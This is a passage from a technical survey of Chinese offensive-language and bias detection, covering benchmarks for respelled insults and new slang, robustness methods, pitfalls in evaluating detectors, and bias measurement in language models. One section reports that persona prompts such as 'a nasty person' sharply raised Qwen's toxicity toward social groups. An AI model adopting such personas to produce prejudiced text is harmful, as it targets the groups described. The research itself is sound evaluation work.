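| MultiPCL, original data | 29 | 14 | 83.1% | 0.798 |
| CPCLDetector, original data | 32 | 16 | 83.8% | 0.813 |
| CPCLDetector, comments and new videos | 30 | 11 | 86.0% | 0.831 |

On the original data, the new detector found three more condescending videos but raised two more false alarms. Its macro F1 is almost the same as the 0.811 that Wang and colleagues reported for MultiPCL, though MultiPCL scored lower when Yang and colleagues reran it.

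Comments seem to help more than the new design does. When the team removed both comment modules but kept the enlarged dataset, accuracy fell from 86.0 to 83.6 percent, about the same as on the original data, so the extra videos contributed little by themselves. The 2.4-point benefit of the comments amounts to about three videos out of 136, mostly through fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues found the difference statistically significant over repeated training runs, but this does not show whether it would hold for other videos.

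Comments also appear only after people have watched a video, so a platform could use them to review videos that are already spreading but not to screen new uploads.

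## Respelled insults and new slang

In a respelled post, the writer replaces an insult's usual characters with sound-alikes, similar-looking characters, Latin letters or emoji. Regular readers of Chinese forums usually still recognise the insult, but no word in the post is an insult by its dictionary meaning. The explicit prejudice therefore resembles implicit prejudice to a detector, as in condescending posts, which often contain no insult.

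A lexicon filter compares strings of characters, so it misses any spelling that is not on its list. An encoder classifier looks up a vector for each character that reflects how people normally use it, but the input doesn't indicate which characters sound the same or look alike. The classifier can still use the rest of the sentence, so respellings reduce its accuracy without making it fail completely. Large language models are pretrained on more respelled text, but they also have to infer the intended word.

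Fixed lexicons fail on new slang even when it is spelled in the standard way. A word may be too recent to be on the list, or it may be an ordinary word with a second meaning. For example, some people now use 安卓, "Android", for people they consider poor or low-class. A filter with this word on its list would also flag ordinary discussions of phones.

### Losses in the benchmarks

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 sentences from ToxiCN, half of them offensive, and made two altered copies of each. A program replaced about 30 percent of the characters with sound-alikes in one copy and replaced words with emoji in the other. The table gives macro F1 scores. The three models in the middle of the table are large models fine-tuned on COLD, while GPT-4o had no training for the task.

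| Detector | Standard spelling | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

The losses of one to seven points may understate how many insults the models missed. Where possible, the team chose harmless sentences that contain insulting words, and such sentences tend to cause false alarms. Respelling hides the insulting words in these sentences too, so fewer false alarms may have offset some of the extra misses.

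The lexicon filter's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003, which suggests that the list ended up matching almost nothing. These scores cannot be macro F1, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 0.33 on a balanced test set.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, measured how often models miss toxic posts whose wording has been altered. They used a language model to find the toxic words in 2,533 ToxiCN posts, then altered those words in eight ways involving sound, shape or meaning. Annotators discarded altered posts that were hard to read, which left about 20,000. The table shows the share of toxic posts each model detected, for six of the nine models tested.

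| Model | Standard spelling | Respelled, average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 86% |
| GLM-4-Air | 89% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 73% |
| o3-mini | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 60% |

Across all nine models, the average fell from 86 to 71 percent. Sound-alike characters caused the most misses, while traditional characters caused none overall. GPT-4o detected 73 percent of the respelled posts when instructed in Chinese but only 44 percent when instructed in English, so a builder should write the prompt in Chinese.

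Newer models also have trouble with altered characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 980 texts with altered character shapes. Two human annotators identified 99 percent of the original characters, even without context. The team compared each model's answer on an altered text with its answer on the original, which gave 176,916 pairs.

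Respelling caused the models to miss a larger share of harmful texts (up 6.1 percentage points) and to raise more false alarms (up 4.7 points). The models kept only 76 percent of their correct answers, but accuracy fell by just 5.0 points because other answers changed from wrong to right.

The models kept 77 percent of their correct answers when the program altered only the words that mattered for the label, and 82 percent when it altered only the surrounding words. Unusual characters can therefore change a model's answer even when the insult is intact. Some of the changed answers may also reflect borderline labels, since two annotators who checked the labels reached a kappa of only 0.33 before they settled their differences.

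Programs made all these alterations, and real writers may be more inventive. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 comments from Xiaohongshu that users had respelled by sound. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly wordplay and typing errors. The best model, o3-mini, had a precision of 0.88 but a recall of 0.54. GPT-4o found 44 percent of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones.

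Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its recall to 37 percent. In Guo and colleagues' example, the model checked for offensive sound-alikes but missed the ones in the sentence, so it judged only the literal meaning.

### Training on varied spellings

One remedy is to show the detector both spellings during training. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, did this as follows:

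1. They selected 10,000 sentences from COLD, 7,000 of them for training and validation.
2. A program replaced some words with sound-alikes and sometimes rearranged the sentence.
3. A sentence encoder turned the original and the altered version into vectors u and v, and the team kept the pair only if their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), was above about 0.6.
4. They trained models on the ordinary COLD data and the altered sentences together, with the same label for both versions of a sentence.

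The third step removes sentences whose meaning has changed. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on respelled text was 75 percent instead of 86. But the encoder probably also gives low scores to respellings it can't interpret, so the hardest examples may never reach the training set.

| Model | Accuracy on COLD, before and after | Accuracy on respelled COLD, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.5% → 82.2% | 80.7% → 82.8% |
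| RoBERTa | 82.4% → 83.8% | 81.4% → 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% → 82.7% | 72.3% → 85.8% |

The small classifiers gained about two points on respelled text. Qwen gained much more, but it also improved by nine points on standard spelling. Its first round of training had apparently gone badly, since Li and colleagues reached 82 percent with the similar-sized Qwen3-8B by ordinary fine-tuning on COLD.

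The benefit carried over to ToxiCloakCN, though it was probably smaller than reported. Wu and colleagues report gains of 7 to 17 points on the sound-alike sentences for the four models that Xiao and colleagues also tested. Before the new training, both teams report the same scores for these models on standard spelling, but Wu and colleagues report lower scores on sound-alikes. The gains are 4 to 8 points when measured against Xiao and colleagues' scores.

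This training did not make RoBERTa flag more harmless text. On COLD, its precision rose from 0.74 to 0.80, while its recall fell from 0.87 to 0.78. Nearly half the altered training sentences are harmless, so unusual spelling alone is a weak predictor of the label.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can make a model flag too many harmless posts. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on ten examples, its detection rate on three kinds of respelling rose from between 51 and 73 percent to at least 95 percent. But the share of harmless posts that it flagged rose from 3 to 31 percent, and using 20 or 40 examples did not help. The model had mostly become more likely to flag posts in general, and native speakers found that it often misread the posts it now flagged.

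Putting ten examples of each kind in the prompt was safer. GPT-4o mini then detected 87 to 92 percent of the respelled posts, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 percent. The harmless posts in this test seem to have had standard spelling, however, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat people who respell words for fun. (The F1 scores that Yang and colleagues report for the original models, around 0.6, are also too low for such small false alarm rates.)

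### Encoders that take in sound and shape

A builder can also give the classifier information about each character's sound and shape, which ordinary character vectors lack. ChineseBERT, from 2021, combines each character's usual vector with information about its pinyin and its appearance in several fonts, so characters that sound the same share part of their input.

MMBERT, the 2025 encoder by Xue and colleagues, goes further:

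1. A speech synthesiser reads the post aloud, and a program draws each word as an image.
2. A speech encoder and an image encoder turn the results into vectors, which small added networks convert into the form that BERT uses.
3. BERT's layers process the text, speech and image vectors together. Each layer contains three "experts", small networks that specialise in one kind of input, and a router decides how much each contributes:

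output = p₁ × text expert + p₂ × speech expert + p₃ × image expert

The weights p₁, p₂ and p₃ add up to 1 and depend on the input. In tests, the router gave the speech expert more weight for sound-alikes and the image expert more weight for text mixed with other symbols.

The model learns to undo respelling in the first stage of training. Xue and colleagues trained the added networks to give the sound and image of a respelled sentence nearly the same vectors that BERT gives the original sentence. They then trained the experts separately, and finally the whole model. The table compares accuracy after training on each dataset.

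| Model | ToxiCloakCN | ToxiCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.1% | 88.8% | 82.6% |
| ChineseBERT | 86.3% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| MMBERT, text and images | 87.7% | 88.9% | 82.7% |
| MMBERT, text and speech | 91.2% | 90.1% | 83.1% |
| MMBERT, all three | 94.3% | 93.3% | 84.2% |

Information about how characters sound helps detection more than information about their shape, and the largest gains are on respelled text. MMBERT beats RoBERTa by 13 points on ToxiCloakCN but by less than 2 on COLD.

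The 94 percent is probably too high for real posts. The same programs altered the training and test sentences, so a model can partly learn the programs' substitutions. Xue and colleagues also chose the best models by their test scores, as on COLD. They did not test MMBERT on a collection like Guo and colleagues' comments, where the writers invented their own spellings.

MMBERT takes 6.3 milliseconds per post on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 3.5 for BERT. The breakdown of MMBERT's computation leaves out speech synthesis, which a platform would have to run on every post.

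A word's sound and shape do not help a model determine its meaning once the model has recognised it correctly. Xue and colleagues reviewed 50 errors from each test set. They attributed 38 percent to missing cultural context and 32 percent to sarcasm or reclaimed terms, such as gay people's jokes about themselves.

### Restoring the original word first

A third approach is to recover the intended text and then give it to an ordinary detector. A program could convert the post to pinyin, list words with similar pronunciations and choose the ones that make the most plausible sentence. The detector would need no retraining, and moderators could check the restored text. But because Mandarin has so few syllables, many innocent phrases sound like insults, and the program could mistakenly change them into insults.

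The closest tests added pinyin to the prompt without restoring the text. With pinyin, GPT-4o found 16 more of the 250 offensive comments that Guo and colleagues collected, but also raised three more false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B found 14 more, with two more false alarms.

Xiao and colleagues' 2024 results on adding pinyin were mixed, although they concluded that it made every model worse. On sound-alikes, it lowered the macro F1 of the three fine-tuned models by two to three points but raised GPT-4o's from 0.727 to 0.741. On standard spelling, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.796 to 0.763. A builder might therefore add pinyin only when a post's spelling looks unusual.

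Fully restoring the standard Chinese is harder. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,099 examples of Chouxiang ("abstract") language, an online style that mixes sound-alikes, emoji, dialect and memes. The best translator into standard Chinese, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 45 percent fully right and about 9 percent partly right. GPT-5.2 got 40 percent fully right. Newer versions of both models exist and may do better.

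Models can often recognise a meaning they fail to produce. Given several possible meanings, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 chose the right one 94 percent of the time, but it translated only 41 percent of the examples fully correctly. A restoration program might therefore work better if it offered the model candidate words instead of asking for a free translation, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

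Chouxiang language began around 2015, partly as a way to evade censorship, but much of it is now harmless play. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply roughly how often models mistook it for abuse:

| Model | Accuracy on toxicity | Harmless examples flagged | Toxic examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 75% | about 10% | about 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | about 30% | about 25% |
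| GPT-5.2 | 69% | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | about 45% | about 20% |

A platform that relied on any of these models would either silence many people who are joking or miss much of the abuse.

A model that recovers the text may still give the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues had models write down the visible text, then the intended message, then a verdict. In 10 to 15 percent of all cases, depending on how strictly the team compared the wording, models read the visible text correctly or nearly so but failed to recover the message. In another 27 to 39 percent, they got both steps right but gave the wrong verdict. Many of these wrong verdicts probably have little to do with spelling, since the models also disagreed with about 35 percent of the labels on unaltered text in a smaller, balanced sample.

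Warning the models about altered characters barely helped. In text form, the warning raised the share of correct answers they kept by about one percentage point.

### Looking up new slang

Restoration is no use for a correctly spelled word with a new meaning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, therefore trained a model called SeTox to search the web for such words:

1. The model reads the post and picks out a term whose meaning is unclear or may have changed.
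2. It sends that term to a search engine and receives short extracts from public web pages.
3. It compares the meanings in the extracts with the way the post uses the term.
4. It labels the post safe or unsafe and explains why.

If the post contains no such term, the model can skip the search. The training set has only 1,595 sentences. It includes 511 with harmless new slang, such as "yyds" ("forever the best"), so that the model does not learn to treat every new word as an insult.

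To find toxic terms for training and testing, Cui and colleagues collected candidates from slang websites, earlier datasets and Weibo. They counted a term as toxic only if the first page of Google results showed a harmful meaning. Qwen3-Max labelled the terms first, and people reviewed the labels in two rounds. The resulting list of 974 terms covers sexual content, crime, immoral behaviour and politically sensitive topics as well as insults, so the scores below are not specific to prejudice.

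The table gives the share of 490 toxic test sentences that each detector found. "Known" and "unknown" refer to whether Qwen2.5-7B, the model underlying SeTox, already recognized the term.

| Detector | All | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five moderation services | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 62% | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without search | 88% | 91% | 85% |
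| SeTox (the same model with search) | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 86% | 90% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Most of SeTox's improvement over the original model came from training. Search added five points overall, but nine on unknown terms and only one on known terms. Search also improved the explanations. Without it, the trained model sometimes gave the right label but invented a meaning for the word.

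SeTox's accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only about 2 of the 134 harmless sentences with new slang, so it was not simply flagging everything. It also did as well as the original model on ordinary text.

The small model's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is five sentences out of 490, and the larger models had neither search nor training on this task. The result shows that a small model with search can match a much larger one without it, but a large model with search might do better.

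The test also favours search because Google results helped determine the labels. A term entered the list only after web pages had documented its toxic meaning, so the test excludes slang too new to be explained online. A search for such words may return only their harmless meaning.

Even a successful search can lead to the wrong classification. In one test sentence, SeTox identified 小仙女 ("little fairy") as a term that can be derogatory, but classified the sentence as safe because it also mentioned acting cute.

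## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's test scores measure its performance on the test posts, which may be very different from a platform's posts. Prejudiced posts are almost certainly much rarer on a platform than in a test set. The share of posts that are prejudiced, called the base rate, strongly affects how far a moderator can trust a flag.

### Precision when prejudice is rare

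Let b be the base rate, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. Then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

COLDetector has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.21 on COLD, where 40 percent of the test posts are offensive. Its precision there is

0.85 × 0.40 / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.21 × 0.60) = 0.340 / 0.466 ≈ 0.73

If only 2 percent of posts were offensive, precision would be

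0.85 × 0.02 / (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.21 × 0.98) = 0.017 / 0.2228 ≈ 0.08

In 10,000 such posts, COLDetector would flag 170 of the 200 offensive ones and 2,058 of the 9,800 harmless ones. A moderator would have to read about 13 flagged posts to find an offensive one, compared with 50 posts chosen at random. But a platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 12 harmless posts for each offensive one. To reach a precision of 0.5 with the same recall, the detector could flag at most 1.7 percent of harmless posts, a twelfth of its current rate.

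The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of posts. About a fifth of COLD's inoffensive test posts are anti-bias speech, and COLDetector flags 62 percent of these but only 11 percent of the others. On a platform with almost no anti-bias speech, precision at a 2 percent base rate would be about 0.14. Recall can also change, usually for the worse. The RoBERTa classifier that Ren, Zhao and Wang trained on COLD detected 14 percent of the offensive comments on Xiaohongshu and flagged 9 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates and the same 2 percent base rate, a moderator would read 32 flagged posts for each offensive one.

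A higher threshold may not solve the problem. Hate speech detectors did poorly on the dataset in *HateDay* (2024), which represents one day on Twitter. Where offensive but non-hateful posts greatly outnumbered hate speech, they also made up more of the highest-scoring posts. Political hate speech was more common than in academic datasets for two thirds of the 12 languages or countries studied. COLD and ToxiCN have no political category, so a builder could not tell from a detector's scores on them how well it handles political hate speech.

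Precision on a platform is easy to measure because annotators only have to label a few hundred flagged posts. Recall is harder. In the example above, only 30 of the 7,772 unflagged posts are offensive, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four of them. It helps to draw more of the sample from posts that scored just below the threshold, as long as the builder then weights the results to match the whole stream.

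### Five checks

Before using a detector, a builder can:

1. Score each class of post separately.
2. Count false alarms on harmless posts that name groups or oppose prejudice.
3. Test the detector on posts that other people collected and labelled.
4. Look for test posts in the training data.
5. Have a second group of people label some of the test posts.

### Scores by class and false alarms

Scores for each class can show that training improved a detector on every class except the one where it was weakest. Deng and colleagues report these scores for COLDetector and for their detector trained on translated English comments.

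| Class in COLD's test set | Trained on translated English | Trained on COLD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an individual | 70% | 80% |
| Attack on a group | 72% | 85% |
| Anti-bias | 37% | 38% |
| Other inoffensive | 56% | 89% |
| All | 60% | 81% |

With Chinese training data, overall accuracy rose by 21 points and accuracy on ordinary harmless posts by 33, but accuracy on anti-bias posts barely changed. A builder who looked only at the overall score would think the problem was mostly solved.

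Each class needs enough posts to give a reliable score. COLD's 668 anti-bias posts give a margin of error of about four percentage points, while 50 posts would give about 13. The classes should also include explicit and implicit prejudice. Ren, Zhao and Wang labelled 314 explicitly and 496 implicitly offensive comments in their test set but combined the two when they calculated recall, so a builder can't tell from their scores exactly how many implicit attacks the classifier missed.

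A builder can test for false alarms on group names by writing harmless sentences that differ only in the group, such as "My new neighbour is from Henan" and "My new neighbour is from Shanghai". A fair detector should give them nearly the same score. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provide ready-made Mandarin tests, and those in *Multilingual HateCheck* include replies that oppose hate speech.

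Giving these sentences directly to the detector is important. Deng and colleagues instead put group names into prompts for CPM-Generate and used a detector to score its output. The detector rated the output offensive more often after "feminist" or "Black man" than after "teenage girls". But classifiers trained on such data tend to associate group names with toxicity, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from prejudice in the generator and how much from prejudice in the detector.

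### Posts that other people collected

A model can behave very differently on two datasets even if it was not fine-tuned on either. In tests by Li and colleagues, zero-shot Qwen3-8B had a precision of about 0.70 on both COLD and ToxiCN, but its recall was much higher on ToxiCN. These figures imply that it flagged about 17 percent of COLD's harmless posts and about 43 percent of ToxiCN's. Despite the extra false alarms, its F1 for offensive posts was higher on ToxiCN, at 0.75 against 0.65 on COLD.

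A builder can get an early warning without labelling any text. Ren, Zhao and Wang used a score called proxy A-distance to measure how much each platform's comments differed from COLD. The score depends on how well a classifier can tell which of two collections a text comes from, and runs from 0 (no better than guessing) to 2 (always right).

| Platform | Distance from COLD | F1 for offensive comments |
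|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Tieba | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| Weibo | 1.67 | 0.43 |
| Xiaohongshu | 1.69 | 0.22 |

F1 is lower on platforms farther from COLD, though with four platforms this could be chance. Distance is also a poor guide to the size of the drop, since Weibo and Xiaohongshu are almost equally far from COLD but F1 is twice as high on Weibo.

Changing the dataset can lower a detector's performance more than changing the language. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on one English dataset and tested it on English, French and Arabic posts from another dataset. They attributed the drop in macro F1 on the English posts to the change of dataset, and any further drop on the French or Arabic posts to the change of language. The drop from changing the dataset was much larger, but they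 did not test Chinese.

The mix of posts may explain part of that effect. Only 12 percent of the new English test posts were harmless. If COLDetector kept the same error rate for each kind of post on a set with that mix, its macro F1 would fall from 0.81 to 0.72. Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore safer to compare across datasets than F1.

Adapting a detector to new posts can also make it worse on the old ones. In the same study, fine-tuning on a few new examples alone lowered performance on the original dataset four to nine times as much as training on old and new data together. Builders should so repeat the original tests after any retraining. Ren, Zhao and Wang do not report how their retrained classifier performed on COLD.

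### Test posts seen in training

Many Chinese test sets share the same posts. STATE ToxiCN, ToxiCloakCN and the set of 2,533 toxic posts with marked phrases all come from ToxiCN, as do the Tieba and Zhihu comments in Ren, Zhao and Wang's test. If a detector was trained on ToxiCN, its training data may include any of these posts with their labels, so a good score on them would not show that it works on new text. Searching for exact and near matches finds most of the overlap. The search should ignore differences in punctuation and emojis, since dataset builders clean posts differently.

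The best score in the STATE ToxiCN competition fell slightly after the organisers banned the use of ToxiCN. This is the closest thing to a measurement of such a leak in Chinese, but the drop may have had other causes, because the teams also changed their systems between rounds.

The builder usually can't search a large language model's training data. COLD has been public since 2022 and ToxiCN since 2023, so both may be in current models' pretraining data. The builder can collect posts written after the model's release and compare the model's results on them with its results on similar older posts. A large drop would suggest that training on the older posts had inflated the results on them, although new slang could also cause it.

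### A second set of labels

A second group of annotators can show how much of a detector's error rate comes from the labels, but average agreement between the groups can hide poor agreement on some kinds of text. In Zhou's irony study, outside annotators agreed with the reference labels on 78 percent of 102 texts, with a kappa of 0.68, which passed the threshold of 0.6 that Zhou had set in advance. Agreement was poor on the ironic texts, where the models' error rate depended heavily on whose labels counted as correct.

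A quicker method is to recheck only the posts where the detector and the label disagree. Ren, Zhao and Wang audited 192 such comments and found that 18 percent had wrong labels. If these were typical of all 715 disagreements, correcting the labels would raise the classifier's accuracy from 64 to about 71 percent. But such an audit can only raise a detector's score, because it leaves out posts where the detector and the label are wrong in the same way.

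The second group should also work without seeing the first group's answers. Ren, Zhao and Wang had one person review another 106 comments, and the reviewer agreed with about 97 percent of the original labels. In the original labelling, two independent annotators had agreed on only 77.5 percent. The reviewer's agreement may have been higher because they saw the existing labels and accepted the doubtful ones.

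### Detectors as judges of what models write

Researchers also use detectors to measure how much prejudice language models produce. For this use, systematic errors matter more than individual ones because they can make one model or prompt look worse than another, whereas individual errors may cancel out over thousands of texts.

Deng and colleagues tested five text generators in 2022. They used COLDetector to score the generators' responses to posts from COLD's training set, and had people rate the responses to 100 prompts, half of which were offensive. The table shows the share of responses judged offensive.

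| Generator | Harmless prompts: COLDetector | People | Offensive prompts: COLDetector | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Generate | 21% | 28% | 43% | 34% |
| CPM-Generate, distilled | 12% | 22% | 34% | 24% |
| CDialGPT-Base | 5% | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| CDialGPT-Large | 5% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| EVA | 3% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Over all prompts, the rates of offensive output measured by the detector and by human raters were similar for most of the models, such as 11 percent each for EVA. The results differed more on the effect of the prompt. Offensive prompts raised the distilled CPM model's rate by 22 points according to COLDetector, but by two points according to the human raters. With only 50 human-rated outputs per cell, the human estimate of this increase could be off by about 17 points, so the gap is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the detector is flawed.

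Deng and colleagues also report that anti-bias prompts carried a high risk of offensive output. COLDetector may have overestimated this risk, because it usually flags anti-bias speech as offensive, and a model that continues an anti-bias post is likely to write more of it. The human ratings can't confirm or rule this out because they don't separate anti-bias prompts from other harmless ones.

It might seem possible to correct for the detector's known errors. If it flags a share s of the output, the true share of offensive output should be

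b = (s − f) / (r − f)

For CPM-Generate, with s = 0.32 and COLDetector's error rates on COLD, this gives (0.32 − 0.21) / (0.85 − 0.21) ≈ 17 percent, far below the 31 percent that people found. For EVA it gives a negative share, which is impossible. COLDetector must have flagged a much smaller share of EVA's harmless replies than of COLD's harmless posts, which is plausible because EVA's replies averaged 13 characters and COLD's posts 49. To correct a detector's scores, a researcher needs its error rates on text from the model under test.

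### Toxicity under different personas

In *Evaluating Prompt-Driven Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-Turbo write about each of 240 social groups in China while playing various characters, and collected about 390,000 answers. When Qwen played "a nasty person", its toxicity score for some groups was up to 60 times as high as when it had no persona. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and used a fine-tuned BERT model only to detect refusals.

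The factor of 60 is misleading because it depends on very small starting scores. Most of the groups with the largest increases scored around 0.01 without a persona. A starting score of 0.02 would have halved the ratio, although no reader would notice the difference between the two scores. Rural people, for example, scored 0.72 with the nasty persona, which is worrying regardless of the ratio. Liu, Feng and colleagues also picked out the ten groups with the largest increases. Across all groups, the median increase for this persona was about eightfold with the most provocative prompt.

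Refusals also distort the scores. Without a persona, responses to a neutral request to "say something" about a group had a median toxicity of 0.24, while responses to a request to say something harmful had a median of only 0.09. Qwen refused about 85 percent of the harmful requests, and its refusals were polite, so they scored low. Toxicity scores should therefore exclude refusals, and the refusal rate should be reported separately.

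The team also tested a remedy in which a second model reviewed Qwen's answers and prompted it to revise them. They reran the prompts that had produced the 1,000 most toxic answers, this time with the reviewer, and the median score fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Some of that drop would have happened without a reviewer, because Qwen's answers vary and the team had selected the worst ones. Rerunning the prompts without the reviewer would have shown how much. It is fairer to compare the reviewers with each other, and Baidu's Ernie lowered toxicity more than a second copy of Qwen did.

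Liu, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may miss nuances in Chinese. They rejected COLDetector because it only labels text as offensive or not, but COLDetector computes a probability before it assigns the label, and they could have used that as a graded score. Anyone repeating the study after Perspective closes will need a replacement of this kind, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

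### Calibrating a judge

Zhou's study of irony includes an unusually careful check of two automatic judges that rated bias in model-written text. The main judge seemed to work on public data, with an F1 of 0.796 on ToxiCN and 0.761 on COLD. But on the study's own texts, it gave overly high bias scores to "analytic rebuttals", which present a position as a reasoned argument. This problem resembles the false alarms on anti-bias speech and was not visible in the public scores.

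Zhou rated 300 texts without seeing the judge's scores, then used these ratings to correct the judge. Zhou's ratings and the judge's had a rank correlation of 0.66 and differed by 0.83 points on average. Ironic prompts raised the judge's bias rating by 0.855 points, so the average disagreement was about as large as the measured effect. The correction mattered because errors that depend on style, unlike random errors of this size, would not largely cancel out over hundreds of texts. The correction still rests on one person's view of what counts as biased.

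The second judge was meant to confirm the results, but it missed nearly all the positive examples in the two public datasets, with recall of 0.004 and 0.028. Yet its ratings on the study's texts had a correlation of 0.45 with the main judge's. This can happen if the second judge ranks texts fairly sensibly but scores almost all of them below the threshold. A researcher who looked only at the correlation might have taken it as moderate support for the results. Zhou decided not to use the second judge as an independent check.

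### Low bias scores without less bias

A model can also get a low bias score for reasons unrelated to fairness. Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024), in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, asked models to complete questions such as "Why are [group] so ...?" and rated the answers with Alibaba's sentiment classifier. It labelled 33 percent of Qwen's answers negative, but only 11 percent of Ernie's. Yet 28 percent of Qwen's answers and 27 percent of Ernie's matched Baidu's search suggestions, which the researchers used as a sign of stereotypes. Ernie seems to produce stereotypes about as often as Qwen, but more pleasant ones, such as that people of Japanese descent are polite.

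Random answers can look fair too. In one task in *McBE* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2025), a model is given two sentences that differ in a word or phrase, such as the name of a group, and chooses the more likely one. It gets each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The more evenly it chooses among the sentences, the higher its score, up to 100 for no apparent bias. A model that always picked the first sentence would choose each one equally often and score 100. The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested scored 87.7 and the largest 77.1. Lan and colleagues conclude that the small model often chose at random because it understood less. Larger models did better on tasks that required recognising bias.

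The wording of the question also affects the results. Zhou gave five models the same 29 claims about social groups in three tasks and compared their ratings for the stereotyped group and a control group. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.80 when the models estimated how many people held the view, 0.28 when they rated an association, and −0.05 when the claim was part of a high-stakes decision. Most outside raters thought the decision task had changed the meaning of many claims, so the −0.05 difference is not evidence that the models decide fairly.

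*Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (Zhou, 2026) shows how sarcasm can lower a bias score. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, estimated how many people in society held each of 73 stereotypes about gender, region and occupation, from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone). Each stereotype came in three versions: a neutral one, the same sentence about a control group, and one in social-media style. About half of the social-media versions were sarcastic.

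With neutral wording, all six models rated the stereotypes as more widely held than the same claims about control groups, by 0.84 to 2.08 points. Sarcastic wording lowered the ratings by amounts ranging from 0.25 points for MiMo-V2.5 to 1.56 for Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen's drop could have causes other than reduced bias. A sarcastic version may praise women's driving to mock it, and a model that takes the praise literally could answer that few people hold such a view. Another model might recognise the insult and give a low rating because the tone seems insincere.

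The design also cannot measure bias in sarcastic text, because it included no sarcastic version about the control group. Suppose a model rates a neutrally worded stereotype 4 and the control sentence 2.5, a difference of 1.5, and sarcasm lowers the stereotype's rating to 3. If a sarcastic control sentence would have scored 1.5, the difference is still 1.5 and the bias is unchanged, but if it would have scored 2.5, the difference has shrunk to 0.5.

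Even the neutral ratings depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Zhou tried three wordings with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 15 of the stereotypes, and the rank correlations between the answers ranged from only 0.18 to 0.47. A model may also give a low rating because it underestimates how common a prejudice is, which could make it worse at recognising discrimination. Zhou did not survey people about these views, so it is unclear whether the higher or the lower estimates are more accurate.

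## How Chinese detection compares with English

A detector's score depends on the test posts and their labels, so a lower score in Chinese than in English doesn't show that Chinese is harder. Some researchers compare a Chinese system's score on a Chinese dataset with an English system's score on an English one, which shows at most how good the available tools are. Others run one multilingual model on similar tests in several languages, which removes differences between models. A few give one model the same text in English and in Chinese. This also removes most differences in content, but the text is usually translated from English, so it contains little prejudice specific to China.

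The better comparisons suggest that detection is usually slightly worse in Chinese than in English. The difference is often a few points for detectors trained on both languages but can exceed ten points for those trained mainly on English.

### Separate systems on separate datasets

In 2022, Deng and colleagues wrote that their Chinese detector, COLDetector, performed far worse than English toxicity detectors such as Detoxify, but they gave no scores for the comparison. They attributed the gap to their simple training method, a lack of labelled examples of veiled offence, and errors from semi-automatic labelling.

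Subtracting a Chinese detection score from an English one doesn't isolate the effect of language. In their own results, Chinese BERT was ten points more accurate when trained and tested on translated English comments than when trained and tested on COLD. Both datasets were in Chinese, so the difference must come from the posts and labels. If the test had used the English originals and produced the same scores, the difference would have looked like a language gap.

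Whether models do better in Chinese or English depends on the datasets. PclGPT scored about 20 points higher at detecting condescension in English than in Chinese. But before Wei and colleagues gave their models a list of rhetorical devices, the models scored 10 to 19 points higher on the Chinese dataset ToxiCN than on two English datasets, probably because only the Chinese task included open insults.

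The gap in resources is easier to establish. Jigsaw's English collection has 1.8 million labelled comments, 48 times as many as COLD.

### One model on matched tests

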